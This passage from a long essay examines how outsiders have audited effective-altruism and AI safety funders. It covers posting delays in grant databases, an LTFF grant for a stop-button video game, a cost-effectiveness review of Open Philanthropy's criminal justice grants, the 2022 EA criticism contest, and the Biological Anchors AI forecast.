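The funder's own categories can also mislead. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of about $1 million to ARENA under capacity building, although ARENA trains people for technical alignment jobs. A commenter pointed out that much of the funder's support for technical training came from that budget, which the audit did not cover. Coefficient Giving's total for 2024 is $168 million once security and fieldbuilding are included, and the $19 million for evaluations would be only 11% of that.

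The auditor and the employee also disagreed about what evaluations are for. The auditor worried that they would reveal when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them. The employee thought that clear evidence of danger could persuade people to accept burdensome safeguards. A list of grants cannot settle this. Since most of the evaluation grants were related to one call for proposals on benchmarks, the 68% may reflect the timing of that call more than the funder's lasting priorities.

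Late-posted grants also distorted a later count. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) added up the grants of several EA funders and first concluded that funding had been falling steadily since 2022. Its estimate for 2025 scaled up what each funder had published so far. Commenters supplied further data, and one noted that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Jacco added an allowance for unlisted grants and withdrew the conclusion, but acknowledged that the corrected years were no longer comparable with the earlier ones, which had no such allowance.

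By 2026 the gaps had become very large. On November 1, Manifund found about $287 million of grants for the year in the two lists that contain most of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants. Coefficient says it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August alone. Apart from the Resolution grant, the missing grants include more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical research group, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

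Lists for past years also keep changing. Manifund counted 226 Coefficient grants for 2025 in a mid-2026 edition of its bulletin and 232 in November. Other funders publish even less. Manifund's Trace database puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's lifetime giving at $47 million but links only 9% of that to particular grants.

An outsider who sees a recent fall in a funder's published grants should therefore suspect a posting delay first. Coefficient's technical giving in fact more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million. The newer totals do not break the money down by research topic, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether evaluations kept their large share.

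### A $100,000 video game

Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, examined a single grant in detail. In July 2022, Lone Pine Games received $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Nicolae wrote that "EA" had approved the grant, but the LTFF made it, and the fund's managers answered for it in the comments.

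Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no mention of the game apart from the grant listing. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since abandoned. Nicolae also doubted that a finished game would have been worth the money, since Miles had explained the problem clearly in two videos in 2017. Nicolae estimated that the same $100,000 could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children.

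The manager who had led the evaluation called the grant bad in retrospect and said he would probably not make it again. He explained that in mid-2022 good projects were hard to find and money was unusually plentiful, partly because of donations linked to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. Another manager said the fund had not tied payments to progress but might do so for a similar grant now. The same manager was reluctant to reclaim money from someone who had tried and failed, and believed that the developer had worked the promised hours.

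The grant's lead evaluator and a colleague did not accept that the LTFF should have analysed it as GiveWell would. The lead evaluator told donors who wanted that kind of rigour not to give to the LTFF. The colleague pointed out that the fund's average grant was about $40,000 while GiveWell's was over $5 million, so the LTFF could not put comparable work into each grant.

The managers also disagreed about whether a successful game would have done any good. Their example was a popular game about an AI that makes paperclips, which had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One manager knew of nobody who had gone into technical AI safety because of it, and thought games of this kind were probably doomed. The lead evaluator knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000, though neither had survey data.

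One failed game is weak evidence about a fund that expects many failures. Nicolae said many other grants had turned out as badly or worse but did not list them, and chose this one because the recipient was a company and not an individual. Readers therefore cannot tell whether this grant was typical.

A commenter suggested that a fairer test would be whether grantees produced what the fund had paid for. A game or video may not find an audience, but it should usually at least get made. If many never were, that would suggest poor vetting or monitoring, even at a hits-based fund. Outsiders could check this with little effort by looking at a representative sample of grants. Sempere came closer to doing so because he had tried to cover two whole rounds.

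The fund was better placed to run this test. One manager asked Nicolae for the other cases to compare them with grantees' internal progress reports. The manager said the fund had commissioned some work on past grants but had been unhappy with the results and was looking for a better approach. Another commenter proposed that funders spend 2% of their grant money on outside review. The same manager said, with regret, that the fund's most notable advocacy grants were private. If some of those grants went well, an audit of the public list would make the fund look worse than it was.

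### A cost-effectiveness model of criminal justice grants

None of these audits estimated how much good a funder's grants had done. In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, Sempere (2022) tried to estimate this for the about $200 million that Open Philanthropy gave to reform American criminal justice between 2013 and 2021. The review isn't about AI, but it contains the fullest cost-effectiveness model of Open Philanthropy's grants by an outsider. Open Philanthropy's staff read it before publication, and it won a prize in a 2022 criticism contest.

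Sempere measured benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health. Most of the largest grants aimed at changing the whole system, so he modelled a national campaign costing $2 billion to $20 billion and multiplied six uncertain quantities:

- the number of prisoners (1.5 to 2.5 million)
- the share whom reform would free (25 to 75%)
- the harm of a year in prison (0.2 to 6 QALYs)
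- the number of years by which the campaign would bring reform forward (5 to 50)
- the chance of success (1 to 10%)
- the share of the credit due to the funder (50 to 100%)

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the ranges are 1.94 million prisoners, a 43% reduction, 1.1 QALYs a year, 16 years, a 3.2% chance and 71% of the credit. Multiplying them gives about 325,000 QALYs. The midpoint of the cost range is $6.3 billion, or about $19,500 per QALY, which is close to the median Sempere reported.

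He ran similar models for a campaign to close Rikers, a notorious New York jail complex, and for two charities working in poor countries.

| | Range per QALY | Expected cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| National criminal justice reform | $1,300–$290,000 | $8,160 |
| Campaign to close Rikers | $200–$19,000 | $837 |
| Cash transfers (GiveDirectly) | $160–$2,700 | $690 |
| Bed nets (Against Malaria Foundation) | $90–$800 | $245 |

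The last column contains corrected figures. Sempere had first reported $76,000 for national reform, which was the average cost per QALY across his simulations. Commenters objected that this average gives too much weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose a $1 billion campaign is equally likely to produce a million QALYs or only a thousand. The cost per QALY is then either $1,000 or $1 million, which averages to about $500,000. But the campaign would produce about 500,000 QALYs on average, or one for every $2,000 spent.

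After the correction, national reform still cost 33 times as much per QALY as bed nets and 12 times as much as cash transfers. The comparison between Rikers and cash transfers changed far more. Sempere had originally estimated $5,000 per QALY for Rikers and $900 for cash transfers, and called the transfers much better. The corrected figures are close enough that a well-chosen criminal justice grant might have matched cash transfers.

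The result for national reform depends heavily on guesses about a campaign's cost and chance of success. A commenter, who disclosed that he had received money from Open Philanthropy, thought that in the funder's position he would have expected a campaign costing $500 million to $5 billion to have a 5 to 50% chance of success. Those guesses make the cost four times lower and the chance five times higher, which reduces the expected cost to about $410 per QALY, between bed nets and cash transfers. The commenter also noted that the American incarceration rate fell by 20% between 2008 and 2019. Sempere replied that this counts in the funder's favour only to the extent that its money caused the fall.

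Open Philanthropy's estimate partly supported his ranking. In a 2020 interview quoted in the review, Chloe Cockburn, who ran the programme, said the funder estimated that a dollar spent on criminal justice reform did about a quarter as much good as one given to GiveWell's top charities. She thought the estimate left out a lot and that the true value was closer to GiveWell's.

The main objection to the model is that it counted benefits to prisoners but left out indirect benefits to their families, to taxpayers and to later campaigns. Sempere thought that including indirect effects would not change the ranking, since deaths from malaria and extreme poverty have them too. He counted the omission of prison costs and reoffending among the model's weakest points and tried to add both in a rough appendix. With the middle value for each input, adding them raises the benefit of a prisoner-year avoided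 by about half. The appendix also sets a value for the number of offences committed before rearrest but never uses it. Including that value reduces the gain to about 40%, still far too small to close a 33-fold gap.

Some indirect effects might be much larger. Another critic argued that the programme's purpose was to build a movement that would make later reforms cheaper, so counting QALYs from the early grants missed the point. Open Philanthropy replied that Just Impact, which it created from the programme in 2021 with $50 million, could raise much more money from others. It also said it had learned lessons from working with Cockburn that it used elsewhere, including to pay more attention to a grantee's leadership. Sempere had guessed that most of the learning would stay with the programme's own staff.

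Neither side put a number on these effects, which would have to multiply the direct benefits of national reform about twelvefold to match cash transfers. A successful movement could have effects that large, but the funder gave no evidence that this one had come close. Coefficient Giving similarly argues that the benefits of its early AI safety grants have compounded as the field has grown.

Sempere's criticism that Open Philanthropy left too slowly was better supported. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that GiveWell's top charities were increasingly hard to beat, but it gave about half of the $200 million after that. He interpreted a jump in grants in 2019 as a first round of parting gifts, and the $50 million for Just Impact as a second. Open Philanthropy explained that the jump came from recording multi-year grants all at once, and that the programme's budget had stayed at about $25 million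 a year from 2017 to 2021. Sempere still wondered why so many of the 2019 grants covered several years.

Open Philanthropy defended the slow exit by saying that grantees had sometimes turned down larger grants for fear that it would suddenly change its priorities, and that a careful departure would reassure future grantees and staff. When it announced Just Impact, it also called the move a "valuable experiment" in starting programmes and then releasing them. But it acknowledged in its reply to Sempere that it might have earned the same trust with less money and more staff time.

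### What the lists leave out

Funders rarely publish the applications they reject. *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (Parikh, 2023) came closest, describing promising projects that the LTFF had turned down for lack of money. The descriptions were fictional, each combining details from one to three real applications. They give donors some idea of what more money might have bought, but outsiders can't use them to find out what became of the applicants.

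Public grant records that leave out rejected applications make it hard to judge a funder's choices. Two funds could publish identical lists of grants even if one had turned down much better projects. A good test would compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. If the two groups did equally well afterwards, the funder's choices between close applicants were adding little. The LTFF scored its applications, so it had the data for such a test, but an outsider would need the applicants' names and scores.

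Funders vary a great deal in how much they publicly explain their grants. Sempere could compare results with intentions because the LTFF had explained its early grants in some detail. According to Manifund, by mid-2026 the LTFF had not posted a payout report in a long time. Open Philanthropy's grant entries are often a few sentences long. One describes a payment to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of its operations. An outsider can tell from this that Open Philanthropy was withdrawing its support, but not why.

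It is even harder to tell what would have happened without a grant. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) explains a small grant to Ought, a nonprofit working on AI alignment. The fund's managers thought Ought was limited more by hiring than by money. They wanted to make it less dependent on its two main funders and to show other applicants the kind of organisation they liked. Ought's later research would therefore be little evidence of whether the grant had worked. Without the managers' explanation, an auditor might have credited the fund for that research.

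Restrictions on how a grantee may use the money do not solve this problem. Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million to Color of Change, a racial justice group, for campaigns about prosecutors and work connected with a film. The grant was half the group's budget for a year. An Open Philanthropy employee defended such restrictions but conceded that money is fungible in some ways. A commenter thought that a group with many projects and plenty of unrestricted income could undo almost all of the effect by moving its other money. To settle this, an auditor would need to know what Color of Change would have spent on the same work without the grant, which even its own managers could only have guessed.

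## Did the 2022 criticism contest examine the funders?

The criminal justice review won $5,000 in the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which ran in the summer of 2022. The contest drew 341 entries, and the judges gave 31 of them a total of $120,000. Few of the winners had much to do with funders. Two examined Open Philanthropy, a third listed ways money can do harm, and a fourth was private. None of the public winners was mainly about AI safety grants.

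### Who ran it and who paid

Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) published the rules on 1 June in *Announcing a contest*. Lizka Vaintrob worked for CEA, Fin Moorhouse for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and Joshua Teperowski Monrad for Effective Giving. They planned to pay $20,000 to each top winner, $5,000 to each runner-up and $1,000 for each honourable mention. They also offered a $100,000 prize, which nobody won, for outstanding work that looked likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" in effective altruism.

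The organisers drew the prize money from the regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The contest to find the movement's mistakes was therefore funded by one of the movement's largest donors. CEA provided organisational support.

The organisers wanted criticism mainly because a nonprofit can keep raising money whether or not it achieves anything, while a company that serves its customers badly eventually fails. Vaintrob and colleagues wanted EA organisations to be scrutinised as rigorously as GiveWell scrutinises charities, even where results are hard to measure. The same reasoning applies just as much to funders. A foundation with a single rich donor is under even less pressure to perform, since it does not have to raise money at all.

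### How the judges chose

The contest accepted work from 25 March to 1 September. Entrants could post their work on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, or submit it through a form, and they could stay anonymous. Anyone could nominate another person's work and receive 5% of the prize if it won.

Under the rules, judges were to ask how far an entry had changed their minds about something important. They were also to look for entries that were critical, important, constructive, transparent about their reasoning, aware of existing replies, novel and focused, though an entry did not need all seven qualities. A careful check that found the original work to be correct could also win.

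The original panel had 13 members, including the three organisers. Four worked for CEA or sat on its board. Three more worked for organisations that make grants or advise donors: Monrad, Open Philanthropy's chief of staff Zachary Robinson, and Charlotte Siegmann, a research fellow at Longview. One of the CEA judges later stepped down, and two new judges joined.

Judges were supposed to step aside if a conflict of interest would stop them from judging an entry fairly, and entrants could ask for particular judges to do so. In several cases, a judge who knew the criticised organisation from the inside saw the criticism differently as a result, and stepped aside. This protects critics from an organisation's friends, but it also loses the vote of the person best placed to say whether the critic had the facts right.

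An entry could win if a few judges strongly supported it, and no judge could veto a winner. The organisers wanted to avoid favouring uncontroversial entries by rewarding only those that satisfied everyone.

The judges cast nearly 800 votes, or about 2.3 per entry. The promised minimum of two votes per entry would have used 682, leaving fewer than 120 to separate about 60 finalists. The winners of the larger prizes received at least four votes, but some honourable mentions received only two, and the organisers warned readers not to treat them as strongly endorsed. Two judges, Gavin Leech and Bruce Tsai, cast more than a quarter of the votes. The panel disqualified about 45 entries, usually because they predated the contest.

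The judges read enough to pick out interesting work but not to check it, although they consulted outside experts on some technical entries. A funder's donors can conclude from an honourable mention only that a couple of people thought the criticism was worth reading.

### What won

The table sorts the winners by their main target, based on the judges' summaries. It counts two posts by Alex Bates, which shared $25,000, as separate winners.

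| Main target | Winners | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and other philosophical questions | 9 | $32,000 |
| GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models | 4 | $27,000 |
| Beliefs about AI | 2 | $25,000 |
| The EA movement's culture and habits | 8 | $16,000 |
| CEA and Animal Charity Evaluators | 2 | $10,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2 | $6,000 |
| Climate and energy | 2 | $2,000 |
| The effects of money in general | 1 | $1,000 |
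| An undisclosed organisation | 1 | $1,000 |
| Total | 31 | $120,000 |

Three public winners were about the grants or methods of funders that support AI safety, if the entry on money in general counts. Together they won $7,000, or 6% of the total prize money. The private entry could be a fourth. Counting GiveWell, which directs donations, and Animal Charity Evaluators, which makes some grants, as funders would bring the number to nine, but neither works on AI safety.

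The two entries about AI came closest to examining the funders. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing the Biological Anchors report, a forecast of AI progress by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Haydn Belfield won $5,000 for a history of nuclear weapons scientists who wrongly believed they were in a race, offered as a warning to people working on AI. Lin and Belfield both questioned beliefs that could affect grants, but neither asked whether particular grants were good.

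One likely reason for the shortage is that reviewing a funder takes a lot of work and the expected reward was small. The average payout per entry was about $350, so an entrant who spent ten person-days, as GWWC did on each of its evaluations, could expect about $35 a day. The organisers did offer to help people find money in advance for large projects, though they might deduct it from any prize.

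Another reason is that critics need published reasoning to examine. GiveWell publishes its models, so Bates could rebuild one and show where it was weak, mainly in its handling of uncertainty. Another winning entry led GiveWell to accept that an earlier correction to its deworming estimates would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. AI safety funders did not publish comparable models. The organisers acknowledged that transparent reasoning makes a project easier to criticise, and cited GiveWell as a good example. As a result, a contest like this will mostly examine the organisations that already explain themselves best.

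The judges may also have had few reviews of funders to choose from. Leech read 170 of the entries, half the total, and described seven recurring patterns. Many academics criticised a version of effective altruism that was years out of date. Other entrants proposed changes that would make the movement more conventional, wanted to split it in two, or worried about its name. None of the seven patterns was about how funders choose grants. His list gives no counts, and the organisers published no list of finalists, so some good reviews of funders may have lost, but probably few entrants wrote one.

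### The entries about funders

The judges praised the criminal justice review for taking on large grants by a powerful organisation. They shared the commenters' main objection, about indirect effects, and at least one judge thought its discussion of Open Philanthropy's motives "insinuated more than was warranted". Leech liked that discussion best. He doubted Sempere's explanations for the funder's behaviour but admired their range.

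Michael Plant received an honourable mention for an entry about how Open Philanthropy chooses causes. The funder divides its money among "worldviews", broad sets of beliefs that favour different kinds of giving. One might prioritise helping people alive today, and another preventing catastrophes. This division is a bigger decision than any single grant, and it affects how much money AI safety gets.

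The judges liked that Plant spelled out assumptions Open Philanthropy had left implicit and recommended other approaches. Plant wrote that he did not understand what Open Philanthropy meant by a worldview and would take it to mean a set of philosophical assumptions, but the judges objected that Open Philanthropy describes the idea differently. The top comment on the post also rejected his interpretation.

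The difference matters for AI safety because how much to value future people is a philosophical question, while how soon dangerous AI might arrive is a factual one whose answer can change with new evidence. A critic who treats worldviews as purely philosophical will miss some of the reasons a funder might have for moving money between them. Still, if a philosopher studying the framework could not tell what its central term meant, Open Philanthropy had probably not explained it well enough.

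Jan Kulveit's entry listed ways in which money can make things worse. The judges called it a fairly comprehensive list of problems for funders to watch for, but complained that it relied on stylised examples and did not explain how likely the problems were or how they might arise in practice. Funders could not tell from the list which of these problems they had. Kulveit did raise the possibility, barely considered in the audits of public grant lists, that grants can damage the field around them. The audits mostly covered whether grants had succeeded or failed, and a failed grant in that sense wastes only the money spent on it. If grants can also damage the field, a funder's losses could be larger than the money it spent.

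Sempere also wrote the private entry. He had shared it with the organisation it criticised, and convinced the panel that keeping it private would lead to a better outcome. The results did not identify the organisation or the complaint. The panel encouraged him to report within 12 months on how the organisation had addressed his criticism, or to publish the original if the organisation had not addressed the core claims.

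This arrangement resembles the way security researchers report software flaws, giving the maker time to fix a problem before they make it public. It gives the organisation a reason to act and spares it a public attack that might be mistaken. But security researchers usually set a deadline, whereas the panel only encouraged Sempere to follow up, and he would have had to decide whether the organisation had done enough. Until he reported back, the public could not tell whether the organisation was a funder or whether his criticism was right.

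### Who signed their names

Seven of the 31 winning entries did not appear under a recognisable personal name. After scoring, the judges learned who had written three of them. Bates had posted both of his entries as "Froolow", and Sam Nolan had posted one about GiveWell as "Hazelfire". A fourth entry, on climate change, appeared under the initials "cwa".

The other three authors used names that showed they were anonymous. "eaanonymous1234" criticised Animal Charity Evaluators, "AnonymousEAForumAccount" criticised CEA, and "AnonymousThrowAway" criticised how EA organisations hire senior operations staff. All three wrote about how organisations in the movement are run. All nine philosophical entries carried their authors' names. The sample is small, but it fits the idea that people in the movement feel freer to criticise its theories than its employers.

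Both public entries about Open Philanthropy were signed, so people could criticise the largest funder under their own names. There is no way to tell from the winners how many people decided against doing so.

Anonymity also has a disadvantage for readers, who cannot tell whether a critic is a former employee, a rival or a rejected applicant, or whether the critic stands to gain if the organisation loses support. Bates's false name probably did some good, though, because most of the judges had to score the work without knowing who had done it.

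### Did the contest want only friendly criticism?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz entered an essay about the contest itself, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022). He argued that the organisers wanted criticism of the movement's tactics and, for the most part, its strategy, but only within a framework they did not expect anyone to question. He summarised this framework as 21 assumptions, including utilitarianism, an emphasis on what can be measured, the importance of EA's reputation, and the belief that recruiting others does good.

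One of the 21 assumptions, that money should reach projects through organisations, applications and grants, was about funders. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with it and with 12 other assumptions, but did not explain why. A reader complained that stating disagreements without defending them was intellectually lazy. Mowshowitz replied that he would never have finished if he had explained them all, and that the explanations would have taken over the discussion.

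His evidence came from reading the rules closely. The organisers had defined "critical" mostly by saying that an entry need not disagree with its target, and he took this as a hint that they would prefer entries that didn't disagree. He thought that asking for constructive suggestions would discourage people from reporting problems they could not solve. He also pointed out that the judges all seemed to be insiders, who would be less likely to reward criticism that insiders did not want to hear.

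The history of the first of these passages suggests a more innocent explanation. *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022), a draft the organisers published in March under their forum usernames, said that an entry should take "a critical or questioning stance". Two readers worried that this would push authors to be more negative than their research justified. Moorhouse agreed and promised to make the point clear in the final rules. The wording that Mowshowitz read as a request to soften criticism was there to stop entrants from exaggerating it.

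Even innocent wording can put people off, and at least two people reported something like this. One reader told Scott Alexander, another blogger, that he had considered entering but decided not to for the reasons Mowshowitz gave. Another person commented under the results that they had wanted to offer a fundamental critique in 2022 but had been unsure it would be welcome, and cited Mowshowitz's essay. His warning may itself have helped deter this second person.

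The judges gave $1,000 to Mowshowitz's essay attacking the contest, although many disagreed with its claims. The organisers admitted that every judge had a conflict of interest in assessing it, so they could not all step aside, though at least one did. Mowshowitz later called the essay "largely a failed experiment" that had probably not changed minds. He also said that winning a lesser prize had "in a sense" proved its point. But winning nothing would presumably have supported his theory too, so the result was a poor test of it.

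### "EA judo" and a hostile panel

Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, released notes offering a broader criticism of effective altruism the day after the contest opened (Nielsen 2022). The notes won $5,000, though he wrote that they were not aimed at effective altruists.

Nielsen used the term "EA judo" for when a member of the movement answers an outsider's valid criticism by saying it only strengthens the case for effective altruism, because it shows how to make the movement more effective. Suppose a critic shows that a funder's grants to AI safety groups have mainly helped AI companies. The funder's supporters could reply that a good effective altruist would therefore stop making those grants. That might be a sensible reply, and the funder might act on it. But the same reply can be given to any criticism, and it doesn't address whether a few donors should have so much influence over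 the field.

The contest's rules made this move easy by defining an important criticism as one that mattered for "our ability to do the most good as a movement". Someone who thought the movement should have less money and power could enter, but would have had trouble meeting that definition. Even so, several judges said they had used the phrase "EA judo" repeatedly since reading Nielsen's notes.

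Nielsen also suggested a second panel of people "strongly opposed to EA", perhaps united by some other ideology. He would not have been surprised if they had chosen different winners. One judge, who described themselves as left-leaning and did not share the consequentialist ethics common in the movement, quoted this idea with approval. That judge had been sceptical of the contest and was pleasantly surprised, but still thought it lacked well-informed criticism from the left. The judge also thought an entry about demographics and power in the movement should have won at least $5,000.

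The organisers could easily have asked a second panel of the movement's opponents to score the same 60 or so finalists, then compared the two lists. Entries that both panels liked would have been hard to dismiss as either flattery or hostility. Where the panels disagreed, readers could have seen what the insiders tended to overlook. But hostile judges might have rewarded rhetoric over accuracy, and they would have been no better than the insiders at checking a cost-effectiveness model. A panel reviewing grants needs people who understand the work and do not depend on the funder, and such people are harder to find than opponents.

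A later critic went through the summaries of the 31 winners and counted only four as criticism of effective altruism. The critic counted a piece if it resembled what a sceptical outsider might write, or if it might make a member think less of the movement or consider leaving. The four were Nielsen's notes, Tyler Alterman's account of becoming disillusioned, an essay on disillusionment by an author named Helen, and Abraham Rowe's list of critiques he wanted to read. Together they won $12,000, a tenth of the prize money. The critic left out Mowshowitz's essay because it was about the contest, and did not say that the other winners were bad.

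This count supports Mowshowitz's claim that the contest mostly rewarded criticism from within, but it is weak evidence of whether the contest examined funders. Neither of the entries on Open Philanthropy is among the four, and none of the four reviews anyone's grants. A critic could prove that half of a funder's AI safety grants had achieved nothing and still fail this test, because readers might conclude only that the funder should choose its grants better.

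### Which kind of criticism hurts?

Alexander, who is also a psychiatrist, thought Mowshowitz had it backwards. In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), he argued that people in power accept sweeping criticism more easily than specific criticism. He had seen psychiatrists cheerfully agree that their whole profession was systemically racist, but take offence when asked why they prescribed one form of ketamine and not another, because the question implied that they personally were failing their patients.

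His example from effective altruism was the criminal justice review. He could not have predicted its conclusion, he could name people who would lose status if it was right, and it had obvious practical consequences. A typical essay urging the movement to be less individualistic had none of these features. He had the impression that the review had "hit a nerve", judging by how closely commenters debated its fairness and arithmetic.

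Zabel (2022), in *[Linkpost] Criticism of Criticism of Criticism, ACX*, reposted the essay on the EA Forum and disclosed that she worked at Open Philanthropy. So at least one employee was willing to circulate an essay that cited a critique of her employer as a good example.

Alexander also thought that big changes of mind usually begin with small anomalies, such as the slight error in Newton's account of Mercury's orbit that Einstein's theory corrected. He suggested that a hundred complaints like the criminal justice review might likewise reveal a deeper fault in how the movement makes decisions. Readers objected that Einstein had worked mainly from thought experiments and used Mercury to convince other physicists. Another reader, who worked in development economics, said that sweeping criticisms often summarize specific failures that experts know well and outsiders do not.

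Both objections are fair, but they do less to weaken Alexander's point about funders. Someone has to look at many of a funder's grants to find out whether it picks good ones, and no thought experiment will show this. If Alexander is right, the contest paid most for the wrong things. It gave $32,000 to philosophy and $5,000 to the only public review of an AI safety funder's grants, and the grants reviewed were not for AI safety.

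Mowshowitz replied that the psychiatrists were only performing, and that anyone who seriously challenged psychiatry at their conference would get funny looks. *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* (2022) includes this reply and a comparison from another reader, who imagined the Catholic Church holding an essay contest about its own sins, with cardinals judging the entries by the teachings of Jesus. The reader argued that nobody who doubted those teachings would bother to enter.

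Alexander answered with the analogy of a pastor who asks his congregation for criticism, hoping to hear that he sings off-key or that the church picnic runs out of food. If someone tells him instead that God does not exist, he may reasonably say that he did not want that kind of criticism, provided he said so beforehand and has thought seriously about the question at some point. The analogy is a good defence of a narrow contest, but it fits the 2022 contest badly because the organisers had explicitly welcomed broad criticism of effective altruism, while advising that focused pieces were more likely to be new. Alexander admitted that he had not checked what they had asked for.

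The defence would work well for a funder. Open Philanthropy could have run a contest for reviews of its AI safety grants alone, and nobody could have fairly complained that it excluded critics of utilitarianism. GiveWell ran a similar contest that autumn for criticism of its cost-effectiveness analyses.

The judges offered explanations for the lack of fundamental criticism among the winners. One speculated that entries questioning the movement's foundations tended to offer fewer practical recommendations because doing both takes too much work. Leech partly blamed the judges' weaknesses, but thought the main reason was that fundamental criticism works slowly. In his account, a reader notices a problem a little sooner each time it comes up, changes over about three years and forgets what started the change. He may be right, but any panel that failed to recognise an important criticism could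 use the same explanation as an excuse.

Leech was more worried that critics had been making some of the same points since 2011. That could mean the movement was not listening, that critics were not reading earlier replies, or that there are only so many obvious things to say. He was helping to set up a public tracker to tell these explanations apart and keep valid criticisms in view. He also noticed that the contest had led people to present ordinary disagreements and small improvements as grand Criticisms, which made them sound more hostile than they were.

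### The FTX test

One entry warned about Bankman-Fried, the donor who was paying for the prizes. *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, published on Medium under the name sven_rone, argued that a movement reliant on very rich donors has an incentive to adopt views that suit them. Its main example was Bankman-Fried, whose donations had gone to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had also covered him very favourably. The essay criticised the movement for failing to identify and publicise such conflicts, and advised readers to stay sceptical wherever its donors' interests were involved.

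The essay won nothing. FTX collapsed in November, within about six weeks of the results.

Before the collapse, at least one judge listed the essay among entries worth highlighting that had not won a prize. That judge was unsure about including it and disagreed with some of its claims, but thought it raised an important risk by pointing out that the movement got a significant share of its money from a few sources.

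A reader of the results, also writing before the collapse, asked why nobody had examined whether Bankman-Fried's wealth came partly from fees on scams, Ponzi schemes and money laundering in the cryptocurrency markets. The reader promised to apologise if there was a good explanation. Someone replied with a link to sven_rone's essay.

After the collapse, a commenter on Mowshowitz's essay wrote that the contest had "utterly failed to do one iota of good" in stopping the disaster. The commenter complained that the top prizes had gone to long, well-formatted essays suggesting small improvements, and that the judges had ignored the one person hinting at the real problem.

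That judgement is too harsh in one respect. The essay recommended scepticism and disclosure but did not predict fraud, as a reader who went looking for it after the collapse acknowledged. Its advice might have made 80,000 Hours more careful in what it published, but would not have revealed that FTX was misusing its customers' money. Discovering this required access to the company's accounts, which no essay contest could provide. Investors with much more at stake and far better access also missed it.

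Hindsight also makes the essay look better than it should. The judges passed over 310 entries, and after almost any disaster someone could probably find one among them that looked wise. A fair assessment would also count the warnings about problems that never occurred.

The stronger complaint is about a risk that was visible at the time. The movement was known to depend heavily on Bankman-Fried, and a donor's fortune can disappear without fraud, especially if it is in cryptocurrency. The judges gave $1,000 to an essay predicting a long decline in the world's energy supply because it could matter greatly if true, even though they thought it dealt poorly with the counterarguments. The essay about donors could have won an honourable mention on the same basis. As few as two votes decided some of these prizes, so its failure may have been bad luck, but the rules did not help. They cautioned entrants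 against criticising a specific individual's actions or questioning their motives, especially without asking the person first. This reasonably protected ordinary people, but it also covered a billionaire on whom much of the movement relied.

The organisers' conflict-of-interest rules were designed for judges with ties to a criticised organisation, who could step aside and let others decide. But Bankman-Fried's money was paying for the whole contest, so replacing individual judges would not have removed the conflict. The organisers discussed the judges' links to CEA and their conflict over Mowshowitz's essay when they announced the results, but did not mention FTX's role in funding the prizes. There is no evidence that this funding influenced a vote.

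A different sponsor might not have solved the problem. The obvious alternative was Open Philanthropy, but its chief of staff was already on the panel, and two of the winning entries were about its grants and methods.

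## Have outsiders tested the beliefs about AI behind the grants?

Every AI safety portfolio depends on beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. A funder that expects powerful AI in 30 years can pay for doctorates and let a new field mature, while one that expects it in three would do better to back people who can contribute now. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the portfolio can be poor even if every grant meets its goals. An outsider who tests the beliefs can review many grants at once without access to the funder's files.

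In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work a person can, at above 10% by 2036. He wrote that he would have given AI safety a lower priority without this belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that the funder had expected AGI too late, had underestimated the danger, and had let both errors determine how it spent its money. He invited people who had worked there to prove him wrong.

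### A forecast built on biology

Yudkowsky's main example was Biological Anchors, a long forecast that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked for comments and warned that the conclusions did not yet reflect the funder's "institutional view", but they still influenced the funder. Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, called the method the "biggest non-trust-based input" to his thinking about AI timelines, meaning the biggest apart from his trust in other people's judgement.

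Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In practice, she meant software that could make the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take with the methods of 2020, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount. She also estimated how fast computing would get cheaper and how much more developers would spend on it. The forecast date is when developers can afford enough computation to train the system.

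Nobody knew the first quantity, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology. A reader replying to Yudkowsky listed the middle value for each, measured in arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations.

| Starting point | Operations needed in 2020 |
|---|---|
| What a human brain does in growing up | 10²⁸ |
| A brain-like network that learns from short tasks | 10³¹ |
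| A network whose size matches the human genome | 3 × 10³³ |
| A brain-like network that learns from medium-length tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| A brain-like network that learns from long tasks | 10³⁸ |
| What all animal brains did during evolution | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. Her middle estimate for transformative AI was about 2050.

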